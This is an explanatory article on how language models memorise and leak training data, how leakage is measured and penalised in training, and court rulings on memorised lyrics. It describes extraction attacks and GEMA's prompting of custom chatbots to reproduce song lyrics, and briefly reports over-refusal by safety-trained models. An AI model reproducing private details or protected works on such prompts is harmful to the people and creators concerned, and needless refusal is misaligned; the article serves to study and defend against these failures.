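# Training-data leakage as a safety rule for language models: how it is detected and penalised

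## Why language models repeat their training data, and what counts as leakage

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of existing text, including web pages, books, program code and sometimes private records. Most of the model's output is new, but given the right opening words, it can also reproduce a paragraph of a newspaper article or someone's telephone number exactly as it appeared in the training text. Such output counts as training-data leakage when the rule in force forbids it. That rule may come from a developer's own policy, a court or a data-protection law, and developers enforce it partly through further training that penalises leaked text.

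### How a passage becomes the most probable continuation

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one, adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation and copyright, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, while other sampling methods add some randomness.

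During training, the program checks these probabilities against real text. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the loss at that place is −log p, and the training loss is the average over all T tokens of a text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ)

After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower L. The formula for L is the same whether the model is learning a rule of grammar or a stranger's phone number.

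In this invented example, each word is one token and the phrase "go to 14" occurs 100 times in the training text. Sixty of those occurrences are in copies of the notice "Parcels for Marta Quill go to 14 Alder Row, Penwick", and the other 40 are each followed by a different word. The average loss over the 100 places is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed shares, which are 60% for "Alder" and 1% for each of the other words. The loss on "Alder" is then −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If the notice had occurred only once, "Alder" would be one of 41 equally likely words, with a probability of 2.4% and a loss of 3.71. No other text continues "go to 14 Alder", so the best prediction for "Row" is close to 100%. With 60 copies, the address is therefore the top-ranked continuation at every step, and greedy decoding will produce all of it.

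A real model keeps no such table of counts. It has to fit all its text with one set of parameters, and training on a sentence once changes them very little, so a sentence seen once usually stays far below its ideal probability. Longer passages are also harder to reproduce in full, because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. A model would reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts if each token had a 90% probability, and three times in five if each had 99%.

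### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer starts from random parameters and minimises the loss above over a general collection of text. One well-known model with 8 billion parameters was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The result, a base model, continues documents and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before pretraining, but quotations, advertisements and boilerplate still recur in otherwise different documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that two widely used web collections, both already deduplicated by document, each contained millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten times or more.

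Fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical cases, a firm's emails or model dialogues. These data are more often private, and developers often train on them several times. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, job applications and clinical cases and measured how strongly the models retained personal details. Retention kept rising long after performance on unseen text had peaked, reaching up to about ten times its level at that peak. It was also greater with small datasets and high learning rates (larger parameter shifts per step). Stopping training at the peak prevented much of this retention, but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise ordinary text, such as a phone number in an email.

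In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model isn't given a text to imitate. The grader may be a second model trained on people's preferences, a program that checks arithmetic, or a leak detector. Reinforcement learning and some kinds of fine-tuning together turn a base model into a chatbot, and developers often call these stages alignment or post-training.

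### Repetition, model size and length of prefix

The standard measurements date from 2022 and are now dated, since the largest model tested had 6 billion parameters. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage and counted the next 50 tokens as extractable if the model reproduced them exactly under greedy decoding. The extractable share rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, prompt length and the number of times the passage appeared in the training data. Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points, and lengthening the prompt from 50 tokens to 450 raised the share from 33% to 65% in the largest model.

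Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated passages, so they are a poor guide to ordinary text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of its training data overall. To check that the models were not just guessing well, they also tested a model of similar size trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the model trained on them.

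Kandpal and colleagues generated text from models without a prefix and counted how often sequences from the training data appeared in the output. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on data without the repeated sequences produced about one-twentieth as much training text.

Newer experiments plant text in the training data on purpose, which lets them show that repetition causes memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters after inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each a random number of times between 0 and 256. With 16 copies of a biography in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could recover the missing one from the larger model almost every time; an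 attacker with only the name did much worse. Memorisation was weaker when the corpus had 500 billion tokens and the same number of copies. It therefore depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus, as well as on the raw count.

Memorization also depends on how a repeated passage is presented in training. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two matched 3-billion-parameter models on book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One was trained on the text in ordinary order, and the other was trained to fill a gap using the text on both sides, with the gap in a different place each time. Ordinary training produced more long exact copies overall (3,279 test windows against 2,230), but with diminishing returns from further repetition. Gap-filling produced fewer at first, but its count rose roughly in proportion to the number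 of repetitions and overtook ordinary training at 128.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorised share grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data. A model with ten times the parameters therefore memorises roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much. The starting level varies far more between datasets: in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuning led to memorisation of 0.015% of general web passages and 4.6% of passages from a collection of company emails. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size once they stopped training at the point where the model performed best on unseen text. However, they scored short secrets rather than 50-token passages, and the set-ups differ in too many other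 ways to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Which passages a model memorises depends on more than repetition. Borkar and colleagues could usually predict them before fine-tuning began, from how low a probability the base model assigned to a passage and how much one training step on it lowered the loss. Among passages that were equally easy to learn, the memorised ones shared many more eight-token sequences with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Removing the 10% of passages with the highest predicted risk roughly halved memorisation on code and chat logs, and nearly eliminated it on web text, books and mathematics.

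### How much a model can store, and when it does so

A language model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits in total. To calculate how much a model had stored, they took the total bits in the strings and subtracted the bits still needed to encode them with the trained model's help. As the datasets grew, the stored amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

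That figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in another experiment with random data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work with invented facts, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and only 1 bit after 100. Only the order of magnitude matters here. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. Extrapolating from tiny models and random strings is risky, but no plausible correction would raise the capacity enough for a large model to memorise more than a minority of its training text word for word.

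When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text with all duplicates removed, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The training passages they still reproduced exactly were the result of good prediction rather than memory.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when memorisation happens, using saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. It compares memorised passages that occur more than five times in that data ("recited") with those that occur up to five times ("recollected"). In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on both groups diverged from the loss on comparable unmemorised text within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, when the model was only just reaching a first plateau on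 a test of basic grammar, it ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages.

They also suggest why some text needs repetition to be memorised. Training on other material kept changing the parameters in ways that undid the memorisation of recited passages, so the model retained them only if it saw fresh copies. The same updates had little effect on most recollected passages. The analysis used 32 passages per group and simulated training steps, so this mechanism is a good hypothesis, not an established fact.

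Wei and colleagues varied when the planted texts were inserted during pretraining. A model trained on them only in the first quarter no longer retained them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than a model trained on them throughout. Models retain text from early in training if it keeps appearing later, so a developer who has to use sensitive text can lower the risk of leakage by placing it early and not repeating it.

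### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece, by any means. *Extraction* is a user deliberately getting the model to output such a copy. *Regurgitation* is the output of such a copy whatever the user wanted. Memorisation is thus a state of the model, fixed during training, while extraction and regurgitation are events that happen in use. A model that never regurgitates may still have memorised a great deal. (Whether the memorised text inside a model is legally a copy is a separate matter, which courts have begun to decide.)

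Researchers have to infer the state from the events, so they need a measure of closeness. Exact copying means that every token matches. For approximate copying, a common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides twice its length by the combined length of both texts, giving a score from 0 to 1. Personal data, meaning information tied to an identifiable person such as an email address or telephone number, have to be judged differently, because a model can reveal the information in any wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls this factual memorisation, as opposed to verbatim memorisation, and its experiments suggest that the two arise under different conditions.

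The invented notice shows how much these definitions differ. The prefix is "Parcels for Marta Quill go to", and the true suffix is "14 Alder Row, Penwick".

| What the model outputs | Exact suffix? | ROUGE-L with the suffix | Near-exact copy? | Address disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the prefix: "14 Alder Row, Penwick" | Yes | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| After the prefix: "41 Alder Row, Penwick" | No | 0.75 | Arguably | Street and town only |
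| To the question where Quill lives: "Ms Quill is in Penwick; the house is number 14, on Alder Row" | No | 0.35 | No | Yes |

A cut-off of 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which von Arx and Dieudonné use, flags the answer with the wrong house number but misses the reworded answer, which gives the correct address. The 50-token test of Carlini and colleagues flags none of the three answers, because the whole notice is shorter than the suffix the test requires. Even the perfect match counts as extraction only if the user was trying to get the address. If a courier's software had filled in the line automatically, the match would count only as regurgitation.

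The table leaves out text that the model can produce but does not rank first. Suppose the model's top-ranked continuation is "the shop" and the address has a total probability of 15%. Greedy decoding never produces the address, so the notice fails the extractability test, but with random sampling the address appears in about one reply in seven. Von Arx and Dieudonné allow for this by multiplying the token probabilities and counting a passage as extractable if the product reaches 0.1%.

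A reworded answer is also a realistic case. Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the larger of these models than against one trained on exact copies. Exact-match results can also be hard to reproduce. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce between 10% and 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same models, most likely because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

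### What resembles leakage but is not

Many chatbots can search the web during a conversation. The software fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input, and the model may copy several paragraphs into its reply. The publisher may well object, but the words came from the page rather than the model's parameters, so training the model to forget the article would not prevent the copying.

A user may similarly coax a model into repeating secrets in its prompt, such as a company's confidential instructions or a customer's file. That is a failure of confidentiality within one conversation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show how to distinguish it from memorisation. They trained models to fill in an applicant's email, phone number and address from a dossier, then removed the dossier and left only the name and application number. If a model still completed the form correctly, it must have memorised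 the details.

In an older sense, "data leakage" means that test questions have slipped into the training data and inflated a model's score. Researchers also call this test-set contamination. It does involve memorisation, as Wei and colleagues found higher accuracy on some standard tests after inserting a question just once, with little or no gain on other questions of the same kind. But the material leaks into the training data, not out of the model, and the harm is a misleading score.

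### The harms, and the four parts of a rule

Developers and lawmakers are concerned about harm to privacy, since a model may reveal a person's details to anyone who asks. Even details that were once public can do damage in a new setting. Another concern is the copying of protected works. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples in which a model, given the opening of an article, produced long stretches of the rest nearly word for word.

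Leakage can also expose what a company trained on. An outsider may not need any copied text to find this out, because membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in the training set, can rely only on the model's unusually low loss on that text. Morris and colleagues could identify training texts with a score of 0.97 out of 1 in some small models from which they could extract nothing. They estimate that the same method would do no better than chance on an average text in a large modern model. However, the texts that Wei and colleagues planted in training data became easier to identify the more often they occurred.

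To turn any of these concerns into a rule that training can enforce, a developer has to specify four things.

- **A forbidden output.** "Long passages from books in copyright" and "home addresses of private people" are different prohibitions, and the reworded answer about Marta Quill breaks only the second.
- **A detector**, the test that decides whether an output counts. It may search for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens), look for patterns such as an @ sign between two names, or use another model as a judge. Text matching in particular has blind spots.
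- **A threshold**, such as 50 matching tokens or a ROUGE-L of 0.5. Wei and colleagues give an idea of how much hangs on the choice of test and cut-off: for Wikipedia passages inserted four times, their 8-billion-parameter model showed a clear trace in the loss, but exact reproduction revealed nothing until 16 copies.
- **A penalty**, meaning any training signal that makes the leaked text less likely. It can be a lower reward in reinforcement learning, a rejected example in a pair of answers, or an extra term in the training loss.

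A penalty of this kind acts on probabilities. If it lowers the probability of the Quill address from 60% to one in a million for a given prompt, the developer has suppressed the address, so the model hardly ever produces it in reply to that prompt. A low probability on one prompt is not evidence of removal, which would mean that nobody could recover the address by any means, including a longer prefix, a different question or further training of the model.

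## Developers' written rules on private and copyrighted text, and how a rule becomes a reward

The Model Spec, OpenAI's long public document on how its models should behave, lists many outputs that the models must not produce. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root-level rules have the highest authority, and neither users nor the businesses that build products on the models can override them. Users and businesses can change many of the other instructions, including the default against insults. The rules on privacy and on creators' work are both root-level.

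### Two rules and their examples

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, the model must decline requests for someone's private or sensitive details, even if they are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context, and the model should still give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

OpenAI gives examples of which personal details a model should share. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email, the model should give the office's contact details, and OpenAI marks a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. If a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should give names and contact details. In another example, a user who wants a business partnership asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social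 security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. The model should withhold the private details, even those that have already leaked online, and suggest another way to approach the company. OpenAI also marks a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation in this case.

The rule on creators is much shorter, with one sentence on respecting creators and their intellectual property while trying to be helpful, and two examples. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is still in copyright, the model should decline to give them in full and offer to analyse the themes. If a user asks it to show a news article from a link, it should reply that it can't bypass paywalls and offer help with the subject. OpenAI doesn't specify how many lines would be acceptable, how to test for a close paraphrase, or how to detect a violation.

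Both rules have an exception for text that the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it, because the user already has the information. The exception covers only pasted or uploaded text, so a user may paste in a chapter and ask for a translation, but may not give only a title or link and have the model translate the chapter from memory. OpenAI also treats disguised output, such as text written backwards or in another language, as equivalent to the original, although a detector that looks for matching words would miss both.

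Both rules cover the output whatever its source, and neither mentions training data. A home address breaks the privacy rule whether the model memorised it, found it on the web or worked it out from other clues, so the rule is wider than a ban on leakage. The rule itself concerns requests, but the same part of the Spec also forbids generating sensitive personal data in general, which would cover a real address that appeared unasked in a sample letter.

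Neither rule covers what the model has memorised, however, so in the terms used earlier, the Spec requires suppression but does not address removal. A model that could recite a whole novel would comply as long as it never did so for a user. OpenAI also accepts that a model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering, which users see at most in summary) may contain material that breaks the Spec's policies.

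### What survived the October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, mainly on other subjects such as how models should relate to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The larger change came on 29 October, when the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced these values, which are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

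The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The order of authority is basically the same, and so are the "red lines", OpenAI's highest-level commitments, one of which is to safeguard people's privacy in their interactions with AI. The account of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz disliked this change because it reduced the emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the order of authority.

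The ban on giving out private information has therefore very probably kept its rank. The rule on creators probably has too, because breaking the law is still a stated concern, but the evidence for this is less direct. The wording and examples of either rule may have changed.

The new privacy material is about a different risk. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a principle called contextual integrity, under which information that is appropriate in one setting may be out of place in another. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and a message it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. The model has this information from the user through its stored context, so this is the confidentiality problem that the previous section separated from memorisation. To detect such a disclosure, a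 detector would have to compare the draft with the user's earlier conversations rather than with the training text.

### Anthropic's principles, then and now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. The version it published in May 2023 was a list of short principles, most of them instructions for choosing between answers. One, adapted from Apple's terms of service, was to choose the response with the least personal, private or confidential information belonging to others. Another, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, was to choose the response that best respected privacy and property rights, among other things.

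Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explains at length the character and judgement the company wants Claude to have. Its few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not privacy or copyright. Claude should weigh privacy alongside many other values, such as access to information. It should also care about creators' rights and not help people infringe them, although Anthropic regards most analysis, brief quotation and parody as legitimate. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October rewrite widened the difference.

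These passages are also about Claude's conduct, whatever the source of the text. The 2023 principle is easier to train on because a grader can directly compare two answers and pick the one that contains less private information. Graders told to "weigh privacy against access to information" have no such direct comparison to make, and two careful graders could disagree about the same reply.

### From a sentence to a score

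A written rule does not change a model until it is converted into numbers used in training. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants and deliberately omits the training method, which may change while that behaviour stays the same. Published research describes several ways to convert a rule into numbers.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of turning written rules into a reward. The researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. They asked raters to try to make Sparrow break one rule at a time and to label whether it had. They used these labels to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that the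 chatbot broke a given rule in a dialogue. During reinforcement learning, this estimate lowered the reward for answers that probably broke a rule, while a separate model rewarded answers that people preferred. After training, raters who were trying to trick Sparrow still got it to break a rule 8% of the time.

Anthropic's constitutional AI method replaced most of the human labels on harmful answers with choices made by a language model. The model compared two answers and picked the one that better fitted a given principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on many such choices and used its score as the reward. The 2023 privacy principle could enter training in this way.

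Both methods fold the rules into a trained model, so a change of rule may require new labels and new training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep the rules separate in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke each policy into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". A grading model reads the user's prompt p and the answer c, and gives each proposition a probability of being true. If φᵢ(p, c) is the probability for proposition i and wᵢ is its weight, then:

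R_total(p, c) = R_main(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_main is the ordinary reward, which comes from a model trained to recognise helpful answers. Satisfying a proposition raises the total reward if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

If the weights are too small, a very helpful answer that breaks the rule still scores higher than one that follows it. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to sets of example answers already ranked according to the policy. For each pair, the fitting procedure adds a loss of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)), which is zero only when the better answer's total reward is at least one point higher. There are only a few weights, so fitting them takes little data or time, and a developer who changes the policy can refit them without collecting new human labels.

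"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" reports an F1 score of 97.1 for its method, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers that were not unsafe and the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not wrongly refuse. The baseline scored lower mainly because it refused too often. Excessive refusal matters for privacy too, since OpenAI's own examples treat refusing to give out a mayor's office number as a violation. But the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The result is good evidence that the method can balance safety and usefulness when the forbidden content is visible in the answer, but it does not show how well the method would handle copied text.

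### A leakage rule in this form

As an illustration, with invented numbers throughout, suppose a developer writes this rule: "Do not give out a private person's home address, and do not copy long passages from other people's work, unless the user supplied the text." It becomes three propositions:

- **Address:** the answer gives the home address of a named private person (weight −4).
- **Copy:** the answer copies a long passage from someone else's work (weight −4).
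- **Alternative:** the answer offers permitted help in place of what it withholds (weight +1).

One user asks a model where Marta Quill lives, and another asks it for a paragraph describing a harbour at dawn. The model writes two answers to each request. One of the harbour paragraphs comes word for word from a little-known novel in the training text.

| Answer | Main reward | Address | Copy, judged from the answer | Alternative | Total | Total with a search of the training text |
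|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "14 Alder Row, Penwick" | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | −1.92 | −1.92 |
| Declines, offers to help write a letter for the courier to forward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Harbour paragraph copied from the novel | 2.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.60 | −2.00 |
| Newly written harbour paragraph | 1.7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

The address rule works as intended. The grader can recognise a name, house number, street and town in reply to "where does she live?" as a home address without access to the training text. It would give about the same score to the reworded reply that the text-matching tests in the previous section missed. It also reads the prompt, so it can check whether the user supplied the address.

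In the harbour example, both paragraphs look like competent descriptive prose, so the grader gives each the same 10% chance of being a copy. The novelist's paragraph then gets the higher total because its main reward is higher, and training on these scores would make the copied text more likely. A larger weight on the penalty would not help, because it would lower both totals equally. Careful human raters would have the same difficulty unless they knew the novel.

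The last column applies if the developer has indexed the training text, so that software can look up any run of words from an answer. The search finds the copied paragraph, so the answer containing it gets a copy score of 1 and the new answer gets 0, which reverses the ranking. Only someone with the training text can build this detector, and for most commercial models that is the developer.

A grader without an index can still detect some copying. It may recognise a famous song because its own training text contained the lyrics many times. It could also use the trained model's loss on the passage, as in membership inference, but a standard legal notice has a low loss just because it is predictable. These clues are weakest for obscure works, and people are also least likely to notice when those works are copied.

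Searching the training text also has faults. A match shows that the words occur there, but so do Bible verses, software licences and quotations that anyone may use, so something still has to judge whether the rule forbids the copy. A search for long runs of words can also miss a copied page if a few words in each line have been changed. For private details, searching the training text for the name and address together would help separate real leaks from wrong guesses. The grader would penalise "41 Alder Row" as heavily as "14 Alder Row", although only the second is real. That may be acceptable in a privacy rule, because a false address can also send strangers to somebody's door, but a developer who counted every penalised answer as a leak would get the number wrong.

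So a workable leakage reward needs a grader for meaning and an index for copying, and the grader must then decide which matches matter. Even then, the reward scores only the answers the model writes during training. If no training prompt draws out the Quill address, the model is never penalised for revealing it. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The company also tests its models against the Spec, using an evaluation suite presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The suite has a few representative scenarios for each part of the document, which is a sensible way to find a rule that a model misunderstands but a poor way to find one memorised address among billions of passages.

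No developer of a leading commercial chatbot appears to have published a reward aimed specifically at training-data leakage. OpenAI came closest in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on that model's risks, which said it had fine-tuned models to reject requests for personal information and removed such information from the training data where feasible. The card gave no reward formula, and rejecting a request depends on what the user asks, not on whether the model has memorised the answer. Researchers have published experimental rewards that measure how similar a model's output is to a known original. Whether any company privately uses something similar is unknown.

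## Court rulings and European duties on memorised text

OpenAI's rules on privacy and creators' work concern what a model outputs. In November 2025 two courts ruled on whether a model can infringe copyright because of what its parameters contain. The High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later the Munich Regional Court held that two language models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics.

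### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and individual verses. The chatbot did not search the web, and its replies contained altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

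The questions were simple, but the set-up was not quite neutral. For GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom chatbots whose instructions described an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. It demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying 6 by 6, whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI had needed 13 steering questions to assemble a few lines, whereas GEMA had only asked for the songs. The lyrics were also too long and complex for the match to be chance.

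The remaining question was whether memorised lyrics are legally a "reproduction", which German courts define as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with technical help. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and that a copy would require a distinct record of the song in the model. The court rejected this in its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The court did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail, because it was enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

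OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while a developer assembles training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the trained model, because they serve no further analysis.

LG München I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, in its chatbot's replies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its related revenue and pay damages. A filter or a training penalty could satisfy the order on replies if it worked reliably, but probably not the order on models. According to the judges, a work stored in a model is still a copy even if extracting it takes full access to the parameters. To comply without a licence, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics or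 stop using the models.

The judgment is not final. OpenAI's appeal was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court in August 2026, according to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

That article is mainly about a second case, which GEMA largely won in the same regional court on 31 July 2026. The defendant was Suno, an American company that runs a music generator, and the dispute concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as copied in full. In the Suno case, as Conventus Law explains, it was enough that the model's parameters contained at least part of a work's content, since audio models discard detail by design.

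Suno also argued that its model has limited capacity. The estimates of bits per parameter in the first section suggest that this is a good argument against the idea that a model stores all its training data. But GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six works, and the court noted that memorisation depends on how often a work appears in the training set. This ruling isn't final either.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court on 3 November that the questions about training are inadmissible, partly because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on these articles. He discusses those questions anyway but warns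 that some of his views are provisional. His main advice concerns articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while answering, rather than text leaked from its training data. The judges have not yet ruled and do not have to follow his opinion.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a stock photo agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had used millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* recounts that, before the judgment, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned its claims about training and about the model's outputs.

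The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in unlawful copies, even if someone else made them. Getty had to show that Stability had imported Stable Diffusion into the country or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy.

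Under the British statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model's weights (its parameters) there would have infringed. The law firm William Fry points out in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty did not argue that the model stored any of its photographs.

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, but held that it is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work, which Stable Diffusion never had. In a passage reproduced by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she described the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over images generated in the past that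 carried its marks.

On 16 December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on secondary infringement. The judge reasoned that the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (reported in Tobitt, 2025). The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, which the law firm Pinsent Masons published before the hearing. The court does not appear to have published a decision yet.

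The judges had very different evidence, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. In Munich, the claimant showed that the models could output nine of the works. In London, the claimant did not allege that the model stored its works, so the High Court did not have to rule on a case where Stable Diffusion had demonstrably memorised a picture. An English court could still find that such a model contains a copy without contradicting much of Smith's reasoning.

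### When does a model contain a copy?

The Munich judges cited Cooper and Grimmelmann, who had argued in general terms that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. American copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A memorised text can be reconstructed from the model, so the model fits this definition from the end of training, before any user prompts it, and regurgitation only reveals the copy.

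They also reject a comparison with the video recorder, a general-purpose machine whose maker does not choose what people record. A model is better at producing some outputs than others, and how much it memorises depends on the developer's training choices.

Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* attributes to Leistner and Antoine the minority view that memorisation falls outside the reproduction right, because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. The Munich court's answer about scattered JPEG data seems right on this point. The comparison with files is weaker in another respect, since an MP3 player plays the same song every time, while a language model may produce a lyric on one attempt and something else on the next.

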